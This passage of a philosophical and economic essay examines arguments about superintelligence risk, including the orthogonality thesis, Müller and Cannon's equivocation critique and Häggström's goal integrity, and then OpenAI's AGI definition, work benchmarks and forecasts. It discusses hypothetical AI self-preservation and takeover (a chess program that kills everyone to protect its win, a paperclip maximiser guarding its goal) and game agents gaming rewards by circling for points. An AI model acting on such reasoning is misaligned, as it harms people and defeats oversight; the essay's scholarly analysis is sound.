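They think both premises are true if we interpret each one charitably, but that the charitable interpretations give "intelligence" different meanings. In the singularity claim, superintelligence is human intelligence made greater in every respect, in line with Bostrom's definition. They call this general intelligence. In the orthogonality thesis, intelligence is skill at finding ways to reach a given goal, which they call instrumental intelligence. This notion comes from decision theory, where a rational agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility. For each action,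 the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The utilities represent the agent's goal, and the calculation takes them as given, so an agent could get much better at the calculation without ever revising its goal.

To expose the change of meaning, Müller and Cannon add a subscript to each use of the word, *g* for general and *i* for instrumental:

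1. Superintelligent(g) AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control.
2. Any level of intelligence(i) can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent(g,i) AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

This version is invalid. Müller and Cannon argue that it can't be saved by counting instrumental intelligence as part of general intelligence, because the orthogonality thesis would then hold only for the instrumental part. Similarly, any size of engine can go with any colour of paint, but it doesn't follow that a fire engine can be any colour, because something else about fire engines may determine their colour.

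A forecast of faster progress could not repair this argument, because general and instrumental intelligence differ in kind. Even if superintelligent(g) AI arrived tomorrow, the orthogonality thesis would still be about intelligence(i). Repairing the argument requires a single notion of intelligence that makes both premises true. A forecast might repair an argument that moves from "does most jobs" to "beats everyone at everything", since those two thresholds differ in degree.

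### Why neither meaning seems to fit both premises

Suppose both premises are about general intelligence. Müller and Cannon point out that people reflect on their goals, especially when the goals conflict, and sometimes change them on ethical grounds. Someone brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could think it over and decide to care about something else. A machine that greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains should be able to do the same. Müller and Cannon take the orthogonality thesis to deny any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals, so they think defending it for general intelligence would take substantial new arguments.

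Suppose instead that both premises are about instrumental intelligence. Programs such as AlphaGo already play Go better than any human, yet they don't threaten humanity, because they have no information about the world beyond the board. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro imagined a chess computer that works out that electricity, computing power and its own survival would help it win. It might conclude that killing everyone is the safest way to win. A frame is the set of things that a problem-solver treats as relevant, and Müller and Cannon reply that this computer has stepped outside the frame of chess.

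Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, while the general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They consider this ability to move between frames an important feature of general intelligence. If a machine has enough general intelligence to threaten humanity, they see no reason why it would stop short of asking whether its goal is worth pursuing.

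Müller and Cannon illustrate this with AlphaGo+++, an imaginary, massively improved Go program. On the standard picture, four thoughts are accessible to it: that it can win by bribing its opponent with money from a bank robbery, that it can't win if someone turns it off, that dominating the world would improve its chances, and that killing all humans would too. Ten other thoughts are supposed to be inaccessible. Some are about right and wrong, such as that it is responsible for its actions, that keeping promises is better than breaking them, and that winning by superior play is more honourable than winning by bribery. Others are about goals, such as that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think this dividing line is arbitrary.

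The list of inaccessible thoughts also includes some plain facts, for example that world domination would involve suppressing people and that stabbing someone hurts them. A program that didn't know these facts would be bad at predicting how people would resist it, so the standard picture is incoherent if it requires such ignorance.

### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that all intelligence is instrumental. He could not think of any aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal. He argued that the standard argument needs only this one notion.

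Müller and Cannon listed four ways to defend orthogonality for a general intelligence. It might be unable to reflect on its goals, be able to but not inclined to, reflect on them but never revise them, or revise them but not act on the revised goals. Häggström rules out the first, because a superintelligence can by definition do any thinking that people can do. He also rules out the last, because an AI system's goal is whatever it acts to achieve. He leaves open how often a superintelligence would reflect on its final goals, which may depend on its design. He mainly argues that it would rarely revise them.

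His reason is a mechanism he calls goal integrity. Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers switching its goal to preserving ecosystems. It hasn't switched yet, so it still compares the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to. Switching would normally lead to fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal.

There are exceptions, such as Häggström's example in which a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. The captor threatens to destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it finds if the maximiser refuses, and promises to build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if the maximiser obeys. The maximiser obeys because that leads to more paperclips, so it gives up its final goal for the sake of that goal and not because of any moral insight.

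In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström use cases like this one to make the orthogonality thesis more precise. These cases are counterexamples to the claim that almost any intelligence can go with almost any goal in *every* environment, but not to the weaker claim that almost every such pair is possible in *some* environment.

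Häggström also finds "accessible" ambiguous. It could mean that the Go program can consider whether a proposition is true, or that the program can also come to believe the proposition. A superintelligent program could consider everything on Müller and Cannon's lists. But greater intelligence can make a false proposition harder to believe. His example is the proposition that the moon is made of green cheese.

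He applies this to the proposition that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal. For an agent that cares only about winning at Go, negative utility means fewer wins. If killing everyone left the number of wins unchanged, it would have zero utility for that agent, so the agent would be right to reject the proposition. If we instead define utility as the world's total pleasure minus its suffering, the agent could agree that killing everyone has negative utility, but it would have no reason to care.

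#### If there are objective moral truths

Häggström admits that his argument could fail if three controversial views in moral philosophy are all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that learning them compels the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If it holds, a superintelligence might be unable to keep a goal like maximising paperclips. He concedes that his case for goal integrity is a little circular, because it assumes that stable goals are possible.

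Even then, humanity would be safe only if the objective morality favoured human survival. Häggström cites Bostrom's example of a morality that requires maximising pleasure. If that morality were objectively correct, a superintelligence would have strong moral reasons to convert matter, including human brains, into whatever yields the most pleasure per kilogram. Müller and Cannon also accept that morality might favour human extinction, though they say that this would undermine the spirit of calling it a risk.

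Häggström credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with suggesting a possibility between these extremes, in which a superintelligence's goals might drift towards one of a limited number of stable end points. Designers would then have less freedom than the orthogonality thesis implies, but they could still try to choose a starting goal that leads to a good one.

### Understanding ethics without being moved by it

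The dispute is about what the orthogonality thesis denies. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), the philosopher Leonard Dung argues that the thesis separates intelligence from final goals, but not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers and still have making paperclips as its only final goal. It could reconsider that goal, but would usually have no motive to change it.

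When the general gives up a battle to win the war, she changes her plan but not her final goal. Her example shows that an agent must be able to reason about much more than one narrow task to be dangerous. It doesn't show that an agent with this breadth will question its final goal. Müller and Cannon conflate these two abilities when they contrast general with instrumental intelligence. AlphaGo is harmless because it lacks breadth, and it would still be harmless if it could question whether Go was worthwhile.

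Both premises can therefore use the same notion of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Müller and Cannon themselves quote this definition, from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, as an example of the instrumental notion. An agent with enough of this ability could be very hard to control, and the definition doesn't limit its goals. Armstrong notes in *General purpose intelligence*, his defence of the orthogonality thesis, that "intelligence" has too many connotations and that "efficiency" or "instrumental rationality" would be a better term. If both premises use "efficiency", the argument no longer depends on the ambiguous word.

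When Müller and Cannon discussed their paper online, a reader made a similar point with a story. A man believes that all of humanity is locked in secret prisons and will be tortured forever unless white wins a certain game of Go. He also believes that the people around him are unconscious simulations, so he would bribe or even kill them to make white win. He would fully understand honour and promises, but would care about them only as far as they affected white's chances. He thinks as a broad, intelligent agent with an overriding goal would.

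Another reader asked for a possible world in which the premises are true and the conclusion false, the usual way to show that an argument is invalid. Müller and Cannon didn't describe one, and answered that they were only testing the standard argument, which they had tried and failed to strengthen. But there is such a world for their subscripted version. In that world, every general superintelligence escapes human control, reflects on its goals and comes to value human life. Purely instrumental systems can have any goal, but are all too narrow to be dangerous. Both subscripted premises are then true, yet superintelligent AI poses no existential risk.

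Müller and Cannon are therefore right that the subscripted argument is invalid. But this imagined world is safe only because reflection leads every superintelligence to value human life, which defenders of orthogonality doubt. In the discussion, Müller and Cannon said one might assume that the results of reflection on goals are not random. That assumption would not be enough, since agents could reliably converge on a goal that was bad for us.

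#### Whether such an agent is possible

Müller and Cannon consider a superintelligence that has moral insight but no moral motivation. They question whether such an agent is possible, and say that an argument that assumes one would not need the orthogonality thesis. On Dung's reading, however, such an agent is an example of what the orthogonality thesis describes, so the argument would still rely on the thesis.

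The best-known reason to think it impossible is moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it. In a 2020 survey of philosophers that Dung cites, about 41 per cent of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards internalism, and about 65 per cent accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths. Dung assumes a strong form of internalism for the sake of argument and considers an amoralist, someone who understands moral theory very well but is completely unmoved by it, as some psychopaths may be. A strong internalist accepts that such people could exist, but says they are not making genuine moral judgements when they say "killing is wrong". She would say the same of a machine that said this and then turned everyone into paperclips, so Dung does not find her view comforting.

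In *Orthogonality Thesis*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a similar point about definitions of intelligence that require reasonable goals. If a machine can build a shell of solar collectors around a star, refusing to call it intelligent doesn't make it less powerful.

Goal integrity is more open to challenge. Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. In one of their examples, as simplified in an online discussion of the paper, Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. She doesn't press it, and on the second day she doesn't paint. They argue that she never fails to pursue a goal she has at the time. A critic replied that her decision not to press the button is irrational, because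 she still wants a blue wall when she makes it and is choosing something that will prevent it.

The critic's reply seems right for a goal about the future state of the wall, since that is what Marian cares about when she decides. Even if Southan, Ward and Semler are correct, they have shown only that abandoning a goal need not be irrational. Southan said in the discussion that an AI might keep its goals for other reasons. Their argument also doesn't imply that an AI that changed its goals would move towards moral ones.

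Dung says a critic can undermine orthogonality only by showing that an agent needs particular final goals to have or learn certain problem-solving abilities. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes roughly this kind of argument. It calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because intelligence evolved together with values, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a reason to doubt that intelligence and values are wholly separate in animals. But developers don't have to produce AI by natural selection, and an AI that valued its own survival could still be dangerous to us.

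Dung offers some evidence that the two can be separated in machines. In reinforcement learning, developers train a system to maximise a numerical reward, and they can make systems very good at maximising almost any reward, including pointless ones. Some game-playing systems have learned to go round in circles indefinitely because this earned points. Dung leaves open whether just any reward could also produce the wide range of abilities that a superintelligence would have. The standard argument can therefore avoid equivocation, but whether the orthogonality thesis is true of superintelligence is partly an empirical question, which this evidence does not settle.

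### From possible goals to likely goals

The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible, so it is a different mistake to treat it, as some people do, as showing that a superintelligence would *probably* have harmful goals. Yudkowsky describes it as a claim that the space of possible designs contains at least one agent of each kind, not a claim about which kind developers will build. Similarly, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) presents it as roughly the claim that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare.

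This mistake can occur even when "intelligence" keeps the same meaning, because the claim about goals changes in strength. As in a motte-and-bailey, the argument moves between the defensible claim that a superintelligence could have harmful goals and the bolder claim that it very likely would. The name "orthogonality thesis" makes the change easy to miss. "Orthogonal" often means "uncorrelated" in statistics, so a reader may take the thesis to be that an agent's intelligence is no evidence about its goals. Someone might then argue that since most possible goals leave no room for humans, a superintelligence would almost certainly have such a goal. But this assumes that developers in effect pick goals at random, and the thesis is only about which goals are possible, not how likely they are.

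In terms of probability, the risk depends on

P(harmful goals | superintelligence),

the chance that a superintelligence would have harmful goals if someone built one. The orthogonality thesis removes one reason for thinking that this chance must be zero. It does not tell us whether the chance is one in a million or 99 per cent. Dung discusses a suggestion by the philosopher Peter Railton that the ability to learn moral values and the ability to learn about the rest of the world may depend on each other. If they do, systems that become superintelligent might acquire appropriate moral abilities by default. Harmful goals could then be unlikely even though the orthogonality thesis, strictly speaking, was true.

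Häggström's conclusion is also weaker than it may sound. He defines a risk as a nonzero probability that something will go wrong, and argues that superintelligence poses one because the Moral Realism Tall Order might be false. A one-in-a-billion chance would satisfy that definition. He adds that he doesn't mean a tiny chance, and puts the existential risk from AI over the next hundred years at about 10 per cent, but he bases that estimate on a separate book, not on the orthogonality thesis.

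The singularity claim raises a similar issue. In the online discussion, a reader objected that most people who worry about AI think that a superintelligence *could* escape human control, not that it definitely would. Müller and Cannon confirmed that they had meant "definitely", but accepted that the argument might not need so strong a claim. With "could" in both premises, the argument supports only the conclusion that catastrophe is possible.

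Arguing that catastrophe is likely requires evidence about how developers give AI systems their goals and how often this goes wrong. The game-playing systems that circled for points are a small piece of such evidence, because their developers wanted something else. Dung says the risk of existential catastrophe is significant if superintelligence is likely and if giving it harmless goals turns out to be very difficult. He calls both assumptions strong.

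## What follows from AI that does most economically valuable work

Predictions of mass unemployment or explosive economic growth often start from a milestone like the one in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". These predictions don't require an AI system to be superintelligent or to have any particular goals. In the charter, OpenAI also promises to stop competing with another safety-conscious project with suitable values, and start helping it, if that project comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But the definition allows many thresholds, so people can disagree about whether the promise already applies, and a conclusion about jobs or growth may hold for one threshold and fail for another.

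### What "most economically valuable work" could mean

"Most" could mean most tasks, most jobs or most of the value. Imagine an economy of ten people, each with a different job that consists of ten tasks. If an AI system is better than the worker at nine of the ten tasks in every job, it outperforms people at 90 per cent of tasks but can't fill a single job. If the tenth task accounts for more than half the pay in each job, as operating might for a surgeon, the system also does less than half of the work by value. A different system that could fill only the six worst-paid jobs would do most jobs, but perhaps only a quarter of the work by value.

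The list of valuable work also changes over time. In AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor call humans "a moving target". When AI makes a task cheap, the task loses much of its economic value, and people move to tasks that AI can't yet do. In 1800, most Americans worked on farms, and machines now do most of what they did by hand. Apart from autonomy, farm machinery comes close to meeting OpenAI's definition for the work of 1800, yet most Americans still have jobs. Similarly, an AI system could outperform people at most of the work of 2026 while people in 2040 do different work. Outperforming people at most of the work that is valuable at the time is usually harder, because AI then has to keep up as people move to new tasks.

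Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the definition describes the world, not an AI system. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people. They expect society to refuse, so AI could not do the researcher's job however capable it was. They call it a category error to test a system alone in a laboratory to find out whether it outperforms people at their jobs.

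We can avoid the category error by reading the definition as a conditional, met if the system *would* outperform people when given the tools, information and permissions that employers give human workers. This is a property of the system, just as a car has a top speed even if nobody drives it. But a system could meet this version of the definition without any firm using it, so the conditional reading gives much weaker support to predictions about the economy. The conditional is also hard to test, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can simulate real workplaces well enough to do so before firms have adopted the system widely.

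Paraphrases of OpenAI's definition of AGI add further thresholds. OpenAI's web page *Our vision for the future of AGI* described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention work. In 2026, heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission*, a news report on the company's newer statement of principles, summarised the charter's AGI as surpassing humans "in many aspects", which pocket calculators and chess programs have done for decades.

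### Whether Claude Opus 4.5 met the definition

Around the beginning of 2026, the AI policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, disagreed in Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter she edits.

Cotra was responding to two definitions at once, OpenAI's and one from Wikipedia, which requires AI to match or surpass people at "virtually all cognitive tasks". She objected that Opus 4.5 could not do a number of useful cognitive things that people do, such as managing a profitable vending machine. This is a reasonable objection to "virtually all" but a poor one to OpenAI's "most", because a system can outperform people at most work and still be worse than them at many tasks.

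She makes a better argument against OpenAI's definition in a footnote. AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) lagged behind people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory. In her view, this explains why they did worse on long, open-ended projects even as they surpassed human experts on one-shot tasks. Most jobs require people to learn as they go and remember what happened last month, so a system without these abilities probably doesn't outperform humans at most work if "work" means whole jobs. Ball had a much stronger case if it means separate tasks with clear instructions. The two could therefore have agreed about everything the model could do and still disagreed about whether it was AGI.

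Cotra didn't think this was the most interesting thing to argue about. She tries to avoid the term "AGI" and proposed forecasting when AI could sustain itself without any humans.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years, a great deal of money depended on the same question, because Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI meant it would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the programmer Willison (2026) traced how the terms changed.

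| Date | Terms concerning AGI |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | OpenAI plans to license some "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner |
| 2023, reported in December 2024 | AGI requires systems able to generate the maximum profits due to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and an independent expert panel verifies it; Microsoft's rights to research methods last until then or through 2030, whichever comes first |
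| February 2026 | The two companies say that the contractual definition and the process have not changed |
| April 2026 | Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence through 2032; OpenAI's payments to Microsoft run through 2030 regardless of technological progress |

The $100 billion test was much easier to apply than the charter's definition, but meeting one threshold does not guarantee meeting the other. A company could earn that much from a popular product that is no better than people at most work. It could also build a system that outperforms people at nearly everything and earn very little, because competitors sell something similar at a low price.

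When OpenAI (2026) announced the April terms, it did not mention AGI. It said that its payments to Microsoft would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this to mean that the clause no longer has any effect. That seems right, because the licence and the payments now have fixed end dates, and a declaration of AGI would not change any of the announced terms.

### Two tests of economically valuable work

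Researchers can't test a system on all economically valuable work, so they test it on a sample of tasks. The two best-known samples give very different impressions of what AI can do. OpenAI built its GDPval benchmark from occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to American GDP. The Remote Labor Index, by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, uses projects that freelancers had already completed for clients on Upwork, an online marketplace. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, compares their designs. The table adds details from Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* and later scores from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

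| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 tasks that experts devised for the benchmark | 240 real freelance projects |
| Type of work | Mostly research and writing, from 44 occupations | Mostly visual and audio work, such as 3D models, video and product design |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Left out | Occupations with little digital work | Physical work, direct contact with clients, and work that takes a long time to evaluate |
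| Counts as a success | Experts like the AI's output at least as much as a professional's | Judges find the AI's output at least as good as a professional's, so that a reasonable client would accept it |
| Best score in February 2026 | 74% | 4% |
| Score of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |

The last row shows that GPT-5.5 did at least as well as the professional on about five in six GDPval tasks, but on only about one in sixteen of the freelance projects.

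The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5 per cent of projects completed when the benchmark came out in October 2025 to 15.8 per cent in the July 2026 update, according to the Center for AI Safety. Clark (2026) reported the update, in which Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved the higher score, in his newsletter *Import AI 464*. Developers have since released stronger models, so today's rate may be well above that. For GDPval, the April 2026 figure of 84.9 per cent is still the most recent one that compares AI with professionals. *GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI's July announcement of its next model, instead used a version that ranks AI models against each other. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for a later model, listed no GDPval result.

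#### Why the scores differ so much

Both benchmarks count a tie with the professional as a success, so the gap doesn't come from a stricter pass mark. The kind of work matters more. Brand and Burnham note that models are generally weaker with images, sound and video than with text. A typical GDPval task is to prepare a price quotation for a medical equipment customer from a spreadsheet of prices. A typical Remote Labor Index project is to make a 3D model of some earbuds from photographs, along with five animations of their features.

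The instructions also differ, though probably less than Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* suggests. That comparison of the two benchmarks contrasts GDPval's detailed specifications with the vaguer briefs that freelancers get from real clients, but Brand and Burnham found that both benchmarks supply all the information the task requires. Neither benchmark lets the system ask questions or respond to feedback.

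The Center for AI Safety found that AI systems are no less successful on the longer projects in the index, so length doesn't seem to be the explanation, even though the freelance projects take people about four times as long. The systems the Center tested couldn't transcribe a piece of music, which is quick work for a skilled professional, but they took minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours.

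Researchers can also make a system look worse by giving it poor tools. In the first round of the Remote Labor Index, each agent had one hour per project and little relevant software. By July 2026, it had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised its drafts. Part of the rise from 2.5 to 15.8 per cent therefore comes from the added time, software and feedback, although the differences between the three models in the July round are large.

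Judging the work is difficult as well. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture should have been based on was malformed. A judge has to open the 3D model to notice. An automated judge tried by the Center for AI Safety passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the human judges did.

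#### What the scores can support

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 74 per cent on GDPval in February 2026, with 60 per cent wins and 14 per cent ties, so it beat professionals outright on most of the tasks. Concluding that it met the charter's definition of AGI would replace "most economically valuable work" with "most GDPval tasks". GDPval leaves out occupations that are mainly physical. It also takes each task out of the job around it, so the system never has to work out what the client wants or keep track of a company's policies. Brand and Burnham expect that even very high scores on such benchmarks would lead workers to delegate tasks and check the results, and would not mean that AI could take over whole professions.

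Sceptics could make a similar mistake with the Remote Labor Index by taking a score of 15.8 per cent to mean that AI can do only 15.8 per cent of remote work. The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and favours projects with a result that judges can see or hear. It also counts only finished projects, so a system that does nine-tenths of a project well and ruins the rest gets no credit for that project, though it might save a freelancer most of a week.

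### From most work to explosive growth

If AI comes to outperform people at most economically valuable work and firms use it, output could explode, because machines can work faster than people and firms can run many copies of them. Whether it does depends on the work that is left over.

Take a process that lasts one hour, and let AI speed up a share *s* of it by a factor of *k*. The rest still takes 1 − *s* hours, and the part that AI does now takes *s*/*k* hours. The new time is the sum of the two, so the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

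1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*).

If nine-tenths of an hour-long process becomes ten times as fast, the process takes 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 hours, making it about 5.3 times as fast overall. If a share *s* of the work becomes *k* times as fast, then as *k* grows without limit, *s*/*k* approaches zero and the overall speedup approaches 1/(1 − *s*). Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

| Share that AI speeds up | AI is 10 times as fast | AI is 100 times as fast | AI is unlimitedly fast |
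|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.9 | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 0.99 | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times | No ceiling |

"Most" means more than half, so the word alone guarantees a ceiling only slightly above 2. The ceiling disappears only when AI can do everything.

The formula also applies to a simple economy in which every product needs fixed amounts of each kind of work and people can move freely to whatever AI can't do. If AI did half of all work instantly and for free, output per worker would double. Doubling over ten years means growth of about 7 per cent a year, and doubling over thirty years means about 2.3 per cent. A tenfold increase over thirty years means about 8 per cent a year. Growth at these rates would stop once firms had finished reorganising around the new machines, unless AI also took over some of the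 remaining work.

#### Weak links

In what economists call "weak-link" models, the least productive parts of an economy limit the whole. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI, and Charles Jones has since used it to explain why very capable AI might raise growth only gradually.

The limit depends on how easily people can substitute one kind of output for another, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. Fixed proportions correspond to an elasticity of zero. A house, for example, needs both a design and a builder, and free designs don't replace the builder. If the elasticity is one-half, a standard model in which workers can move freely gives a limit of 1/(1 − *s*)², where *s* is the share of work AI does. That limit is 4 when AI does half the work and 100 when it does nine-tenths. At an elasticity of 1 or above, there is no limit, because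 buyers switch so readily to what AI makes cheap. Someone who expects AI that does most work to cause explosive growth could therefore defend the inference by showing that substitution is this easy. This sufficiency bridge would need evidence about how people and firms spend their money as well as about what AI can do.

The historical evidence mostly supports the weak-links argument, which says that the weakest sector will hold back long-run growth. Narayanan and Kapoor, who make this argument, point out that annual growth during the Industrial Revolution averaged less than 3 per cent and that the internet barely affected GDP. These are good precedents for a technology that does much of the work and leaves the rest to people, but weaker ones for a technology that could do all of it, because no such technology has ever existed.

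#### The remaining share can shrink

A defender of explosive growth can reply that *s* won't stay constant. The ceiling in the bottleneck formula doubles each time the remaining share of work halves. If AI halved that share every year, the ceiling on output would double every year, far faster than any national economy has sustained.

This is a good reply to anyone who treats today's bottlenecks as permanent, but it also makes an assumption about speed. On the Remote Labor Index, the best success rate rose more than sixfold between October 2025 and July 2026, but the share of projects that AI failed to complete fell only from 97.5 to 84.2 per cent, a reduction of about 14 per cent. If the success rate kept rising, each further gain of the same size would remove a larger fraction of what was left. But these figures don't show whether AI will take over the last tenth of the work as quickly as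 the first. The last tenth may contain the hardest tasks, or ones that customers or the law reserve for people. People may also invent new kinds of work that AI can't yet do, which would increase the remaining share.

Most economic arguments for explosive growth start from a higher threshold than "most work". *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveys models in which AI automates both production and research. More output then pays for more machines, the machines produce more ideas, and growth keeps accelerating. The paper also cites an estimate of roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if developers build AI that can broadly substitute for human labour. Someone who starts from AI that does most work therefore needs a progress bridge, an explanation of how it becomes AI that does nearly all work, including research. Even then, Narayanan and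 Kapoor would object that producing new findings is not the main bottleneck in science.

### From most work to mass unemployment

The growth calculation assumes that people whose work AI takes over can move to the work that is left. Suppose again that AI does half of all work for free and that every product still needs the other half from people. If everyone moves, output doubles and nobody is unemployed. If nobody can move, half the workforce is idle and output doesn't rise, because the people who already do the remaining half can't do more. The effect of AI that does most work could therefore range from a boom with full employment to mass unemployment without growth, depending on how many people can move. Mass unemployment and explosive growth together are easier to explain if AI does practically everything, because output can then grow without the people AI has displaced.

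There is some evidence that demand for human work is moving. OpenAI studied the freelance market with Upwork, and its *Work at the Frontier* (November 2026) reports that demand for freelance services was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's picture of workers as a moving target, but it doesn't follow that the freelancers who lost work got the new projects.

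Evidence from studies of employees is mixed. Karger and colleagues cite American research that found a 13 per cent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. A Danish study found similar falls among early-career workers, but the falls were not closely linked to firms' adoption of generative AI, so something else may have caused them.

Karger and colleagues also asked economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, forecasters with strong records and members of the public about this inference directly. Respondents made predictions about the American economy, first without assuming a particular rate of AI progress and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and matches them on cost and reliability. This scenario is at least as demanding as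 many readings of OpenAI's definition.

Even on that assumption, the experts predicted annual growth of only about 4 per cent by 2050, compared with 2.5 per cent in their overall forecast. They expected labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, to fall from 62 to 55 per cent. They attributed about half of that fall, or around 10 million jobs, to AI. This is different from a rise in unemployment, because people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed. A loss of that size would be serious, but it is much smaller than we would expect if each task AI took over removed a worker.

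These are opinions about a situation no one has experienced, and economists may be relying too heavily on the past. The scenarios also describe what AI can do, not how widely firms use it, so respondents could expect modest effects because they expect slow adoption. Economists' forecasts diverge considerably in the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they disagree about the effects of highly capable AI, and less because they disagree about when it will arrive. Much of their disagreement about jobs and growth would therefore remain even if they agreed on when AI will outperform people at most work.

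## Expert surveys and forecasts that ask about different thresholds

Expert forecasts of AI progress cover many different thresholds, and the same people can give dates decades apart for different ones. A recent example comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with very good records of predicting events). The panel answered its eighth set of questions between 20 April and 11 May 2026, and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the results.

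### One panel and two thresholds

One question used a benchmark from METR, an organisation that tracks the length of software tasks AI systems can complete, measured by the time a human expert needs. Panellists estimated when a model would reach 80 per cent success on tasks that take an expert eight hours or more.

Another question was about AGI, which the Forecasting Research Institute defined as a commercially available system that meets two criteria:

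- It can "outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation", judged by performance in 2025, on "at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks that they perform".
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

| Median answer | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Year by which 80% success on eight-hour software tasks is as likely as not | 2030 | 2028 |
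| Chance that, before 2100, most panellists will agree that AGI exists | 80% | 80% |
| Year in which this happens, assuming that it does | 2050 | 2047 |

The 2050 date depends on the assumption in the last row. If someone thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the panel will ever agree, and a 50 per cent chance that it will do so by 2050 if it ever does, their overall chance of agreement by 2050 is 40 per cent (0.8 × 0.5). On the same assumption, the experts gave a 75 per cent chance by 2065, or 60 per cent overall. The date by which they gave an overall chance of 50 per cent is therefore between 2050 and 2065. This is only approximate, because it multiplies medians from different answers. The experts were also predicting an agreement, and people might argue for years about whether an existing system qualifies.

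A writer might report that experts expect AI to do a full day's professional work by 2030, then discuss what will happen when AI outperforms professionals that year. The experts gave AGI a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2039 if it arrives this century, or about 20 per cent overall. Their chance for 2030 can't be higher than that, so the writer has treated a chance of at most about 20 per cent as if it were 50 per cent.

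In both groups, the median dates for the two thresholds are about twenty years apart. The panel's forecasts therefore don't support a progress bridge, in which the writer would argue that AI able to do day-long programming tasks will speed up AI research and soon lead to the rest.

The 2030 date may be too late. When the survey opened, the best model could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80 per cent success, and the median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This is good evidence that the panel underestimated progress on software tasks, but weaker evidence about lawyers and managers, whose work the benchmark doesn't cover.

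Even the institute's summary describes AGI in two ways. A footnote defines it as a commercial system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The top performer is much harder to beat than someone at the 90th percentile, so a reader who copies the footnote's definition attaches the 2050 date to a higher threshold.

#### Good forecasts of benchmarks

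Forecasters can also be right about a low threshold without being right about a high one. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* looks back at a survey in which forecasters' median predictions of 2025 benchmark scores were about right. The same people gave a median date of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, but their success with the benchmarks doesn't show that this date is right.

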